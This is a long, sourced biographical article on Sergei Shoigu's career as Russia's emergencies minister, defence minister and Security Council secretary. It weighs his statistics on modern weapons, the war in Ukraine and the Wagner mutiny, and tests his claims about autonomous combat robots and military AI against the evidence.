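# Sergei Shoigu's career: emergencies minister, defence minister and secretary of Russia's Security Council

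## From construction engineer to head of the Emergencies Ministry, 1977–2012

Sergei Kuzhugetovich Shoigu, born on 21 May 1955 in Chadan, a town in the Siberian republic of Tuva, is a Russian official who has held senior state posts since 1991. He trained as a construction engineer, ran the national emergency service for some twenty years and became a general without a career in the army. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin put him in charge of the Defence Ministry, where he became a public voice on new weapons, combat robots and military artificial intelligence. His posts, in order:

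- 1977–1988: construction jobs in Siberia, from foreman to head of a building trust
- 1988–1990: Communist Party work in Abakan and Krasnoyarsk
- 1990–1991: deputy chairman of the Russian state committee for architecture and construction
- 1991: head of the Russian Rescue Corps
- 1991–1994: chairman of the state committee for emergencies
- January 1994 to May 2012: emergencies minister
- 11 May to 6 November 2012: governor of Moscow Oblast
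- 6 November 2012 to 12 May 2024: defence minister
- since 12 May 2024: secretary of the Security Council, the body in which the president and senior officials discuss security policy

Most Russian ministers work under the prime minister, but the president himself directs the ministries with armed personnel, which Russians call the force ministries. They include defence, the interior and emergencies. Under the 1993 constitution the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted on the prime minister but until 2020 had no vote on ministers. A force minister who kept the president's confidence could therefore stay in office through changes of government. Shoigu kept his post while President Boris Yeltsin dismissed four prime ministers between March 1998 and August 1999. The Economist's *Master of emergencies* (2015) called him the only person to have served in every government since the Soviet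 collapse.

### Building sites and party work

The Federation of American Scientists' *General of the Army Sergey Kuzhugetovich Shoygu* (2003), which reprints the Emergencies Ministry's CV of its minister alongside translated Russian press reports, is the fullest dated record of his early career. Shoigu graduated from the Krasnoyarsk Polytechnic Institute in 1977 as a construction engineer. After two years as a foreman in Krasnoyarsk and Kyzyl, he moved to Achinsk, where between 1979 and 1984 he rose from site superintendent to head of a trust, a Soviet state building firm. He was then deputy manager of a trust in Sayanogorsk, and from 1985 to 1988 he managed two more in Abakan. His projects included the Achinsk oil refinery, the Sayanogorsk aluminium plant and a railway wagon factory.

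Shoigu's job included overseeing forced labour. According to The Moscow Times' *Shoigu at 60*, he was in charge of 10,800 prisoners building the Sayanogorsk plant when he was 28. (His CV has him moving to Sayanogorsk in 1984, and he turned 29 that May, so he could have been 28 there for only a few months.) His book of stories, *Pro vchera* ("About Yesterday"), describes an earlier case at the refinery site in 1980. The authorities had cleared prostitutes and others they considered undesirable out of the cities hosting the Moscow Olympics, and sent a trainload of women to Achinsk under armed guard to plaster and paint. When the women refused to work, management brought in forewomen from the prison camps, who clipped off the women's manicured nails with pliers and threatened to cut off their fingertips next.

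In 1988 he became second secretary of the party's city committee in Abakan, and in 1989 a regional inspector in Krasnoyarsk. Biographies differ on two minor points. The CV lists the Krasnoyarsk job as a party post, while a translated 1999 article in the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta places it in the Komsomol, the party's youth league. A short biography on the industry site Neftegaz.RU dates several of the construction jobs a year or so differently.

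In 1990 Shoigu moved to Moscow as deputy chairman of the Russian republic's construction committee. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The rise and fall of Sergey Shoigu* attributes the move to talent that people in the capital had noticed. Connections probably helped too, since his father had risen to deputy chairman of Tuva's Council of Ministers. Yeltsin, then the leader of the Russian republic, had also been a builder before becoming a party official.

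### The corps, the committee and the ministry

The Soviet Union had no proper disaster service. *EMERCOM*, an article from about 2003 by the British defence institute RUSI, explains that the job fell to civil defence troops who trained for war and often lacked equipment for anything else. The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 showed that the country had no legal basis for a disaster response, no permanent body to direct it, and no professional rescuers with their own transport.

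Shoigu headed three successive bodies that filled it. The first was the Russian Rescue Corps. Nezavisimaya Gazeta credits him with thinking of it in May 1991, but the Russian government had decreed the corps on 27 December 1990, so he can have shaped it but hardly invented it. The corps soon gave way to a state committee for emergencies, in April or in August 1991 depending on the biography. This second body became important on 19 November 1991, when Yeltsin merged it with the headquarters of Soviet civil defence. The committee thereby took over about 20,000 troops from the Defence Ministry and answered directly to the president. On 10 January 1994 Yeltsin made it a full ministry, known in Russian by the initials MChS and abroad as EMERCOM. (Nezavisimaya Gazeta dates this to November 1994; RUSI gives the January decree.)

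The minister commanded his own troops, rescue teams and aircraft, supervised the money set aside for disasters, and could ask the army for help. Authority was concentrated in Moscow, which RUSI considered an advantage in a country of Russia's size because one centre could control many scattered teams. But local units had to wait for approval before they acted. The ministry had no public telephone numbers, and people had little faith in it to handle local emergencies.

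Shoigu told the newspaper Vedomosti that of the aircraft he took over in 1991 "only one helicopter was able to fly", and that it flew once. The Moscow Times' *Dissecting the Ministry That Shoigu Built*, written as he left in May 2012, put the ministry's annual budget at 180 billion roubles ($6 billion) and reported that it was believed to have 350,000 staff. Most of the increase in staff came from the national fire service, which moved over from the Interior Ministry on 1 January 2002. Ten years later, firefighters made up 220,000 of the 350,000. The other 130,000 or so are a better measure of the organisation that grew up around the original corps and the civil defence troops.

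Shoigu added mobility. RUSI lists Il-76 heavy jets that could switch from carrying aid to dropping water on fires, Ka-226A light helicopters for rescues in large cities, and amphibious vehicles for floods. The central airmobile unit kept teams on call around the clock, ready to take off within 30 minutes. In June 1998 he announced a plan to replace 36 military bases with 11 mobile rescue centres and to keep aircraft at four sites instead of two. He also wanted to turn the civil defence troops into a rescue service wholly outside the armed forces. This had not happened by the time of RUSI's article, which describes a civil defence force made up mainly of professional soldiers.

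Outside judgements of the ministry are mostly good. In 2011 its airborne search-and-rescue team received the highest classification from the UN's search-and-rescue advisory group, and an official of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had worked with the ministry for 16 years, called Shoigu "an enlightened and experienced partner". Within Russia, its service was uneven. During the deadly wildfires of 2010, bloggers found that several regional branches had spent firefighting money on expensive SUVs. Shoigu replied that the cars were only 1.5 percent of the vehicles the ministry had bought. The ministry's head of equipment supply said that about a third of the firefighting equipment needed replacing, and a deputy captain in Moscow told The Moscow Times that his unit had four old fire engines and too few people. In 2003 police arrested General Ganeyev, the ministry's head of internal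 security, in a corruption case, and he later received a 20-year sentence.

### A general from outside the army

Shoigu never served in a military unit. He received a military rank because his ministry took over the civil defence troops, who remained soldiers and needed officers to command them. Nezavisimaya Gazeta reported that in 1994 he asked for 122 generals' posts for his staff and for the rank of army general, in practice the highest in Russia, for himself. He was made a major general instead. Many biographies date that promotion to 1993, and Novaya Gazeta Europe presents it as a reward for his conduct in the political crisis of that October, but RUSI's date of October 1994 fits better with the reported request. He became a lieutenant general in May 1995 and a colonel general in December 1998, and Putin made him an army general in May 2003. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute,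 wrote in 2012 that he had reached that rank because the ministry was militarised.

He surrounded himself with people who did have combat experience. His first deputy, Valery Vostrotin, had commanded a unit in the storming of the Afghan president's palace in 1979, and other staff were veterans of the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

Officially these forces carried weapons only to protect themselves while they cleared mines or delivered aid, but the distinction between self-protection and combat was not always clear. In May 1993 Shoigu was directing a convoy with food and medicine for Tkvarcheli, a town in Abkhazia under Georgian siege, when Georgian fighters fired on it. He called on the Russian military over an open radio frequency to suppress them with air and ground strikes. The convoy got through and evacuated some residents.

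### Neftegorsk, 1995

The service did some of its hardest work after an earthquake destroyed Neftegorsk, an oil workers' town in the north of Sakhalin island. The earthquake struck at about one in the morning on 28 May 1995 and brought down the five-storey blocks where most people were asleep. It killed 1,989 of the town's 3,977 residents and injured another 750, according to The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1995, a Devastating Earthquake Struck Sakhalin* (2025). Shoigu, who was there, puts the number of dead at 2,040.

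According to his book, the rescuers set up their headquarters beside a half-dismantled ice-hockey rink and put the administration, canteen, hospital and morgue in one place, with lists of the living and the dead. They searched with dogs, but lime dust burned the animals' noses and eyes, and the dogs had to rest for two or three hours at a time. So the rescuers stopped every crane, bulldozer and generator for half an hour or longer, called into the rubble for anyone alive to shout or knock, and listened. The first time they did this, Shoigu writes, they heard people at more than twenty points, and crews then worked towards each one slab by slab.

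Rescuers could not save everyone they found. When concrete had crushed half of a person's body, lifting it would kill them within perhaps twenty minutes, while leaving it in place could give them two or three hours more. Shoigu recalls a trapped oil worker whom the crew kept alive for almost a day. He says that nobody, including him, was willing to order the slabs lifted until the man asked for vodka and told them to get on with it. These are one participant's recollections, published long afterwards, and the count of twenty points has no second source. The state resettled the survivors and abandoned the town.

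In a television interview soon afterwards, catalogued by the archive Net-Film, Shoigu and his host discussed Russia's lack of a single seismic observation system. The ministry later worked on the problem. In its 1999 report, published by the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC), it offered foreign partners joint projects on a system to monitor and forecast seismic risk, mapping software to predict the effects of a major earthquake, and a mobile unit to test how well buildings would withstand one. These were proposals for cooperation, so they are weaker evidence of the ministry's work than an operating network would be.

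### Popularity and politics

Shoigu went to every major disaster and some minor ones, and gave short orders in front of the cameras, his face almost expressionless. The Moscow Times thought he radiated a confidence that most Russians had longed for. By 2002 he often came second only to Putin in polls on which politician people trusted most. His standing brought the ministry money, which the Defence and Interior Ministries envied. Researchers from the University of Birmingham, whose fieldwork RUSI published, heard complaints from elsewhere in the defence establishment that the Emergencies Ministry took funds from the defence budget, picked the best people and so held back reform of the army. But its pilots got their flying hours and its aircraft had fuel, which much of the army could not count on.

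Shoigu earned Yeltsin's trust in October 1993, when opponents of the president barricaded themselves in the parliament building and Yeltsin's circle feared that the army would refuse to move against them. Yegor Gaidar, the deputy prime minister, called volunteers onto the streets of Moscow, and Shoigu agreed to arm them. Nezavisimaya Gazeta reports that 1,000 submachine guns were sent on his personal orders, while Novaya Gazeta Europe reports 1,500 assault rifles in three vehicles. The army obeyed Yeltsin, and the weapons were never handed out. Novaya Gazeta Europe also wrongly links Shoigu's medal "Defender of a Free Russia" to this episode. The decree cited in the Federation of American Scientists profile dates from March 1993 and honours his conduct during the failed coup of August 1991.

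He showed little interest in party politics. In 1993 he withdrew from a list of parliamentary candidates almost immediately after joining it, and in 1994 he said he could hardly imagine joining any party. But in April 1995 he joined the organising committee of the prime minister's movement, Our Home Is Russia. In October 1999 he became leader of Unity, a party the Kremlin had just created to stop a rival bloc of regional leaders. Unity took 23.3% of the vote that December, close behind the Communists, and prepared the ground for Putin's presidency. Shoigu was a deputy prime minister from January to May 2000, and when Unity merged with its former rivals into United Russia in 2001, he became one of the new party's co-chairmen. He remained emergencies minister throughout. He led the party as a service to the Kremlin, and his power still came from his ministerial post, which he held at the president's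 pleasure.

### Six months in Moscow Oblast

On 11 May 2012 Shoigu took office as governor of Moscow Oblast, the region around the capital, by appointment rather than election. Ruslan Tsalikov, a long-serving deputy, went with him. Shoigu held the post for 179 days, and neither The Moscow Times' profile nor Novaya Gazeta Europe's mentions any measure he took as governor.

On 6 November Putin dismissed the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, and replaced him with Shoigu. Bratersky (2012), in *Shoigu Seen as Ideal Fit to Head Defense Ministry*, attributed the choice to Shoigu's popularity with the public and his loyalty to the Kremlin. His new ministry's budget for the coming year was 2.1 trillion roubles, almost twelve times what he had managed at the Emergencies Ministry.

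## Defence minister, 2012–2024: reform, rearmament and war

A Russian defence minister runs the ministry that recruits, pays, trains and supplies the armed forces. He allocates the military budget, signs weapons contracts and can order readiness checks on any unit. He answers to the president, who as commander-in-chief decides whether to use force and approves the state armament programme, the long-term plan for what the forces will buy. The General Staff is responsible for operations. Its chief, Valery Gerasimov, took over in the same week as Shoigu and was formally his first deputy, so Shoigu bore some responsibility for its plans.

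Shoigu did not control the arms factories, most of which belong to state corporations supervised by a deputy prime minister. The defence minister is their customer and can argue over prices and delivery dates, but cannot manage the plants. Shoigu's record therefore consists mainly of what the ministry bought, how well it prepared and supplied the troops, and how truthfully it reported on both.

### Serdyukov's reforms, kept and undone

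Putin dismissed Anatoly Serdyukov over a series of scandals and criminal cases, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Serdyukov, a former tax minister, had started a sweeping reform called the "New Look" in 2008, after Russia won a short war with Georgia despite the poor condition of its army. The military journalist Aleksandr Golts wrote in Republic.ru (2021) that nearly half of the tanks and armoured vehicles hurriedly taken out of storage for that war broke down before they reached the border.

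Senior officers disliked Serdyukov because he was a civilian, and they also disliked the tax officials he had brought into senior ministry posts. According to the analyst Sergey Smirnov, a group of Putin's associates from St Petersburg wanted one of their own to succeed Serdyukov, but Putin preferred Shoigu because he belonged to no clan.

Shoigu kept the main aims of the reform. He went on replacing conscripts with professional contract soldiers, and he set up a command for special operations forces, which could intervene quickly in neighbouring countries or against terrorists. But Russia had fewer and fewer young men fit to serve, and in early 2013 he had to raise the conscription quotas. The army even called up Chechens and other men from the North Caucasus, whom the authorities considered a security risk.

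Most of the changes Shoigu reversed were ones that officers had resented. He removed the tax officials, chose deputies from the military, reinstated officers whom Serdyukov had sacked, increased the number of service academies and revived historic units that the reform had dissolved. Serdyukov had broken up most of the army's divisions into smaller brigades. Shoigu began to form divisions again, and in July 2016 he said that south-western Russia had gained four divisions, nine brigades and 22 regiments since 2013. He also wore a general's uniform, and in 2013 he ordered the ministry's civilian staff into uniform and had every barracks start the day with the national anthem.

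Golts later judged the outcome harshly, arguing in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS) that the Kremlin had gone back to a modified version of the Soviet way of running the armed forces. The return of divisions and of dismissed officers fits that description, though Shoigu never made that choice alone.

His own contribution was the snap inspection. From early 2013 the ministry put whole military districts on alert without notice, so that commanders had no time to rehearse or hide broken equipment. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of his official biography, the purpose was to find out what was really going on in the army. The inspections also worried NATO. The Vienna Document requires European states to tell one another about large exercises in advance, but it exempts exercises held without warning to the troops involved.

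By 2015 the results of the reforms looked good. Evelyn Farkas, who had recently been the Pentagon's senior official on Russia, told The Economist that the forces under Shoigu had shown organisation and logistics "that we have not seen before". She was judging the seizure of Crimea, the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the first weeks in Syria, none of which required Russia to supply a very large army against a well-armed state for months.

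### The share of modern weapons

The figure Shoigu quoted most often was the share of modern weapons, which the Defence Ministry calculated. Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Minister Sergey Shoigu holds teleconference with top military brass* reports that the president ordered that modern arms make up 70% of the total by 2020 and stay at that level.

*What Does Modern Mean?* (2017), a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, explains the definition of "modern" weapons, drawing on the commentator Viktor Murakhovskiy. A 2005 Russian state standard calls a weapon modern if it equals or surpasses the best comparable foreign type in combat, technical and usage characteristics, or if it has no foreign equivalent. The ministry separately sorts its equipment by condition into five categories, from new items under factory warranty to items awaiting disposal.

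The definition of "modern" does not depend on age, so an upgraded tank from the 1970s can qualify. The blog's example of a new weapon that is not very modern is the Pantsir-S air defence system, which was designed in the late 1980s and early 1990s but entered service only by 2012.

In November 2017 Shoigu put the share at 58.9% and said it had grown fourfold since 2012. The blog pointed out that four times the 2012 figure of 16% would be 64%. The head of one of the ministry's research institutes had given 58.3% for 2016, so the share had risen by only 0.6 percentage points so far in 2017, although Russian factories deliver much of their output in the last months of the year. The share then rose faster, and Shoigu announced 68.2% in December 2019, after deliveries of more than 6,500 new and upgraded items, according to Interfax's *Army received over 6,500 items of new, upgraded weaponry in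 2019* (2019).

In December 2020 Shoigu reported 70.1%, just above the target. According to the state news agency TASS (2020), Putin gave figures of "over 70%" for the conventional forces and 86% for the nuclear forces at the same meeting. A year later Shoigu reported 71.2%, according to TASS.

In July 2021, two months before a parliamentary election in which he was one of the ruling party's leading candidates, Shoigu told helicopter workers in Rostov-on-Don that Russia had the highest share of modern weapons of any army in the world. Golts replied in Republic.ru that no other army publishes such a figure, so Russia was competing only with itself. American tanks and aircraft are regularly upgraded over decades of service, so their "modern" share would hardly change. Russia needed the measure because it had neither replaced nor properly maintained its weapons from the early 1990s until the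 mid-to-late 2000s.

He also objected that the category put the new Su-57 fighter together with upgraded Su-24 bombers and T-72 tanks, types that had been in service for almost half a century. Nobody outside the ministry could check the total, except for the strategic nuclear forces, on which Russia gave the United States data under the New START treaty. Golts wrote that Shoigu could claim 70% or even 120% for everything else.

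Golts reckoned that the state had paid for the weapons twice, because it also covered arms firms' debts. It spent 800 billion roubles on paying off their loans in 2016 and another 200 billion in 2017. In 2019 Yury Borisov, the deputy prime minister for the defence industry, said that the firms owed about 2 trillion roubles and that their interest payments, about 200 billion a year, cancelled out their planned profits. The state wrote off 350 billion more in 2020.

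Some of the newest weapons hardly arrived. Russia had planned to have more than 2,000 Armata tanks by 2020, but mass production had still not started in 2021. Regular deliveries of the Su-57 fighter were due to begin in 2016. The first aircraft was ready in late 2019 but crashed on a test flight, and the next took another year.

Russian Defense Policy's *The Most Modern Army* (2021) carried a translation of the article, and a reader objected underneath that "modern" was based on real criteria and that the armament programmes had delivered thousands of aircraft, vehicles, ships and precision weapons. The reader also argued that money was not the obstacle, since the ministry failed to spend a tenth or more of its procurement money each year, and that it bought few Armatas because it had chosen to upgrade the T-72 and buy the T-90M instead. The blogger agreed that the forces had become more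 capable since 2011, but replied that Shoigu never disclosed how much of his total was new and how much was upgraded, and that many of the upgrades were slight.

Upgrading old weapons can be sensible. In *Advanced military technology in Russia*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) describe modernised weapons as stopgaps where new ones are not available, and argue that Russian technology needs only to be good enough to contest an opponent's advantage. But the percentage of modern equipment is a weak measure, because it rises when the ministry scraps old tanks as well as when it buys better ones, and it leaves out ammunition, spare parts and trained crews.

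Borisov gave the official answer in May 2022, when he said that the effective use of the latest weapons in Ukraine was "proof that we have been moving in the right direction" and that these weapons achieved better results with fewer troops, according to TASS's *Russia's latest weapons offer better results with fewer troops in Ukraine* (2022). He had been Shoigu's deputy for armaments until 2018, and he was speaking less than two months after Russian troops retreated from the outskirts of Kyiv.

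### Syria as a proving ground

Russia began its air campaign in Syria on 30 September 2015. Its air force had just received hundreds of new aircraft and helicopters, along with precision weapons, but almost none of them had been used in combat, according to Lavrov (2020) in *Russian Aerial Operations*. Even top generals were unsure how the campaign would go. The navy also used the war to test its weapons, and in October Shoigu reported to Putin that cruise missiles launched from the Caspian Sea had hit targets nearly 1,500 km away. Engineers from the arms firms worked alongside the troops and watched their products in use.

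Officials gave very different totals for what they had tested:

- In February 2017 Shoigu told the State Duma that the forces had tried out 162 types of "contemporary and modernized weapons", as Michigan Public (2017) reported. Ten fell short of expectations, and AP noted that he did not name them.
- In August 2017 Igor Makushev, a deputy head of the General Staff, spoke of more than 200 weapons. The same report by TASS (2017) added that Borisov had earlier given a figure of more than 600.
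- In early 2018 Putin mentioned 215 new types, according to Majumdar (2018), in *Russia's Military Used 215 New Weapons Systems in Syria*.
- In July 2021 Shoigu raised the number to more than 320 types, in TASS's *Over 320 types of weapons tested in operation in Syria*.

The study by Bendett and colleagues, published two months after Shoigu's last statement, gives a figure of over 600, but that figure is older and comes from a press report of February 2018. The Media Line's account from that time attributes it to Borisov and describes it as covering new weapons "and other military equipment", which makes it broader than Shoigu's count of weapon types. Borisov's total was already three times Makushev's in the summer of 2017, so further testing does not explain the gap. Neither Shoigu nor Borisov explained his method, so it is unclear, for instance, whether an upgraded version of a helicopter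 counted as a separate type.

Some weapons described as "tested" may also have been tested very little. In February 2018 Russia sent two Su-57 fighters to Syria, although observers doubted that they were fully operational. Officials also disagreed about the results. Six months after Shoigu admitted to ten disappointments, Makushev said that every weapon tested had met its specifications and that the defects had not affected any mission.

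The ministry acted on what it learned in Syria. In August 2017 it signed contracts worth more than 170 billion roubles with 17 arms firms, mostly for precision weapons that had been used there, according to Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry signs contracts worth 170 bln rubles with defense cos* (2017). Shoigu told the Rostov workers that one of their helicopters was a product of the campaign and now had weapons that outranged the enemy's portable anti-aircraft missiles. The war also advertised Russian arms to foreign buyers, and Algeria reportedly bought twelve Su-34 bombers after they had flown in Syria. But the rebels and jihadists Russia was bombing had no air force or long-range air defences, so its pilots learned little about fighting an army that had both.

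### The invasion of Ukraine

In December 2021 Shoigu reported that the forces had received more than 5,000 weapons that year and that 95% of their equipment was in working order, according to Novichkov's *Shoigu outlines Russia's military priorities for 2022*. On 11 February 2022 he and Gerasimov met the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, and Shoigu denied that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. The invasion began thirteen days later. Shoigu probably knew the denial was false, since he already had troops in place along the border and accounts of the decision to invade put him among the few people around Putin who took part in it.

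On 11 March 2022 Shoigu told Putin that everything was going to plan. Russian forces had not taken Kyiv, and at the end of the month they began to withdraw from the area around it. Putin had ordered the attack and the General Staff had planned it, but the ministry was responsible for the state of the troops and their supplies. Its record on both looks far worse than it did in the reports of 2021.

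The army ran short of soldiers first. Years of recruiting professionals had not made it large enough for this war. After Ukrainian counter-offensives in September 2022, Putin ordered a mobilisation, and Shoigu announced that it would call up 300,000 reservists. He promised that they would go to the front only after training, but some died there less than two weeks after being called up. By 28 October, he reported, 82,000 of them were in the combat zone.

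His figures for losses were no more reliable. In September he said 5,397 Russian soldiers had died. Three weeks later the independent Russian outlet iStories, citing sources close to the Kremlin, reported more than 90,000 killed, seriously wounded or missing. The second figure covers more than deaths, but that does not come close to explaining the gap.

The troops also lacked basic equipment. Volunteers at home raised money and sent drones, vehicles and medical supplies. In a paper for SCEEUS, the researcher Samuel Bendett describes these deliveries as crucial to the army. To replace its losses, the ministry took old armour out of storage. Oleh Ivashchenko, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, says that 80% of Russia's military equipment is outdated, according to Ukrinform's *Only 20% of Russia's military equipment consists of new generation systems*. Russia's first deputy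 prime minister, Denis Manturov, maintains that the share of modern weapons has stayed above 70% throughout, according to TASS's *Russian army stocked with 70% modern weapons*.

Each man speaks for one side in the war. Ivashchenko counts only new generations of weapons, while the Russian figure also includes upgraded old ones. Even so, a steady 70% is hard to reconcile with an army that has lost much of its best equipment and re-equipped its units from Soviet stocks.

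Western assessments suggest that rearmament under Shoigu strengthened some branches of the armed forces but did not build the reserves for a long war. Chatham House's *Assessing Russian plans for military regeneration* (2024) expected the needs of the war on land to limit spending on new aircraft, and described the navy's losses in the Black Sea as embarrassing. It still rated Russia's air defences and growing stock of long-range weapons as serious threats to NATO. Chatham House (2025) later judged that domestic production could not fully meet the country's needs.

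### Prigozhin and the Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin complained most loudly about supply. He had founded and financed the Wagner Group, a private army that did much of the fighting for the city of Bakhmut. Wagner had its own commanders but depended on the Defence Ministry for shells. On 5 May 2023 Prigozhin published a video in which he demanded to know where the ammunition was and blamed Shoigu and Gerasimov for tens of thousands of Wagner casualties. Prigozhin was directing the assaults himself, which gave him a reason to blame the ministry for the losses. Shoigu did not reply in public.

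In June Shoigu ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. This would have ended Wagner's independence, and Prigozhin refused. On 23 June he accused the army of a missile strike on Wagner's camps and sent his men into Russia. He said the ministry had deceived the public and the president with stories of an imminent Ukrainian attack. Within a day Wagner practically controlled Rostov-on-Don and had a column on the road to Moscow. The column turned back after the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, intervened.

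Shoigu stayed out of sight during the mutiny, while Putin went on television to call it treason. On 26 June the ministry released a video of Shoigu at a command post, though Novaya Gazeta Europe noted that it was unclear when it was filmed. Russian media speculated that his removal had been part of the deal that ended the mutiny. He remained in office for almost another eleven months and Wagner lost its independence, so the ministry got its way on who commanded Russia's armed formations. But it had let a contractor grow strong enough to seize a city that housed one of the army's main headquarters.

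### The International Criminal Court warrant

On 25 June 2024, six weeks after Shoigu left the ministry, the International Criminal Court announced arrest warrants for him and Gerasimov over missile strikes on Ukrainian power stations and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men were responsible for the war crimes of attacking civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians, and for the crime against humanity of inhumane acts.

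Shoigu acknowledged on 1 November 2022 that Russian forces were destroying Ukrainian energy facilities, so the strikes are hardly in dispute. The legal argument is about whether the targets were military. The judges held that even where a power plant might count as a military target, the harm to civilians was clearly excessive compared with the expected military gain.

Russia's Security Council, where Shoigu was by then secretary, dismissed the warrant as void and called it part of a Western "hybrid war". Russia does not belong to the court and rejects its jurisdiction. The court has no police force and does not try absent defendants, so it could try Shoigu only if Russia handed him over or a member state arrested him during a visit, as member states are obliged to do.

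## Combat robots and artificial intelligence under Shoigu's Defence Ministry

While the forces waited for new tanks and aircraft, Shoigu's ministry was paying for drones and unmanned ground vehicles. He talked about them publicly for eleven years, and in May 2021 he said that Russia was producing robots able to fight on their own. Whether that was true depends on whether the robots were autonomous or remotely controlled.

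### Remote control and autonomy

The Uran-9, Russia's best-known combat robot, is a 12-tonne unmanned armoured vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket flamethrowers. According to Chatham House, its operator can be up to four kilometres away. The operator watches the pictures from its cameras, and steers and fires it by radio. An autonomous version, once ordered to search an area, would navigate, pick out a target and open fire without further human input.

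Many machines fall in between. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, distinguishes automated machines, which follow a fixed script, from autonomous ones, which work without detailed rules and so are harder to predict. Artificial intelligence, such as software that recognises objects in a picture, can make a weapon more autonomous or just help its human operator, so a person may still decide every shot fired by a weapon "with artificial intelligence".

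Russian military writers use the term "robotechnical complexes" for both remote-controlled and autonomous machines. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study for an Estonian defence institute, found that the Russians had never specified how much autonomy they wanted. They expected it to develop gradually and to differ between tasks such as moving and shooting. Shoigu could therefore call a remote-controlled vehicle a combat robot without misusing the term.

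### Shoigu's statements, 2013–2024

He began as a critic. In June 2013, seven months into the job, he told a ministry conference call that the drones, ground robots and unmanned submersibles Russian firms were developing for the forces were inferior to foreign ones. The Moscow Times' *Domestic Weapons "Inferior"*, which carried the report by the state agency RIA Novosti, quotes him blaming backward factories, badly managed contracts and a shortage of skilled staff. His later statements were more optimistic:

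- 15 March 2018, at a forum called "Russia – the Country of Possibilities": the army's drones had increased from 160 a few years earlier to almost 1,800. Combat robots were close to finishing their trials, and he hoped serial production would begin that year, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018).
- 2020, at the Army-2020 arms exhibition: he had seen robots with neural networks in their controls and "artificial intelligence elements", which were already a serious weapon. Chatham House also quotes a statement from about 2021 that artificial intelligence had to go into the weapons that would shape the future forces.
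- 21 May 2021, in a lecture for the educational series New Knowledge: serial production of combat robots had begun, and they could fight on their own.
- 26 August 2021, live on the ministry's television channel Zvezda: there were already "dozens of combat strike robots", with weapons that reached up to 5 km, according to TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills*.
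- 21 December 2021, at the ministry's annual board meeting: troops had used serially built strike robots on a large scale for the first time, in that autumn's Zapad-2021 exercise, TASS reported.
- 10 January 2023, in a conference call with military leaders: the forces would draw on their experience in Ukraine and Syria, and would "actively use artificial intelligence technologies" to improve control and communications, as Roshchina (2023), in *Shoigu wants to introduce artificial intelligence into Russian army*, reported.
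- February 2024: troops in Ukraine would receive drones controlled with artificial intelligence. He gave no models, numbers or delivery dates, according to Pervy Technicheskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Drones to Appear in Russian Army*.
- 17 April 2024, at an inspection of new equipment near Moscow: robotic vehicles for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded had to reach the front as soon as possible and be as cheap as possible.

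The rise in drone numbers is plausible. By 2021 Russian brigades and divisions had their own drone companies, and drones had flown around the clock in Syria. But nearly all of them could only observe. The Orion, the first armed drone officially in Russian service, did not arrive until late 2020, so the air force had to send pilots on strikes in Syria that a drone could have carried out. Shoigu admitted in August 2021 that the forces had lacked combat drones there.

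Three weeks before that admission, he had told factory workers in Krasnoyarsk that there were now lots of attack drones, and spoke of drones with a range of thousands of kilometres, according to Interfax's *Drones, combat robots evolve into serious weapon*. If he meant Russian drones in service, he was exaggerating. Chatham House gives the Orion a range of 250 km and lists only two Russian models that could fly thousands of kilometres. The state had just signed a supply contract for one, the Altius, and did not expect to receive the other, the Okhotnik, before 2024.

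### The claim of May 2021

Shoigu's lecture reached foreign readers in two versions. The Turkish agency Anadolu's report, published by Yeni Şafak as *Russia launches mass production of combat robots* (2021), used the term "mass production". TASS's English version, reprinted by the Georgian site bm.ge, described "serial production" of robots "capable of fighting on their own". Serial production means building a settled design repeatedly, sometimes in quite small numbers. Shoigu claimed that factories were already producing robots that could fight without an operator, but he did not name a vehicle, and military experts debated which one he meant.

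Chatham House names eleven robot models that Russian firms had developed by 2021, including machines for clearing mines and fighting fires. The Uran-6 had cleared mines from more than 50 hectares around Palmyra, Aleppo and Deir ez-Zor in Syria, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units*. Among the armed models, the best candidates for Shoigu's description were the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta, a much lighter vehicle of about one tonne that can carry a machine gun, scout for artillery or haul supplies. Both took part in Zapad-2021.

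The evidence for serial production is mixed. Six weeks before the lecture, the ministry had announced its first unit with strike robots, to be equipped with five Uran-9 systems of four vehicles each. TASS's *Russian Army to set up first military unit armed with strike robots* reported that the army had previously used the vehicles only individually. Twenty vehicles and Shoigu's later "dozens" are consistent with a small production run.

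But on 1 October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Ground Forces, told the ministry's own newspaper that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta would enter service only in 2022. Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes that trials in 2022 would help decide how many to buy. In *From Hype to Humiliation*, an article for a Ukrainian outlet, Kohanets dates the Uran-9's acceptance to 2019. Salyukov is the better source, since he commanded the troops who were to receive it. The factory may well have been building a standard model by May 2021, but the army had not yet decided how many it needed, so "mass production" is far too strong.

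Nothing supports the third assertion. Chatham House wrote in 2021 that, apart from experimental prototypes, all of Russia's drones and ground robots were remotely operated. Nadibaidze found that Russia was better at remote control and automation than at machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence that would let a weapon recognise targets on its own.

The Uran-9's trial in Syria shows how far it was from fighting alone. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, described the results at a conference in April 2018, a month after Shoigu had predicted serial production within the year. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, summarises them:

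- The operator could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings, when its designers had intended a range of up to three kilometres.
- He lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- Its sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away. Interfax had given a range of five kilometres for its weapons by day.
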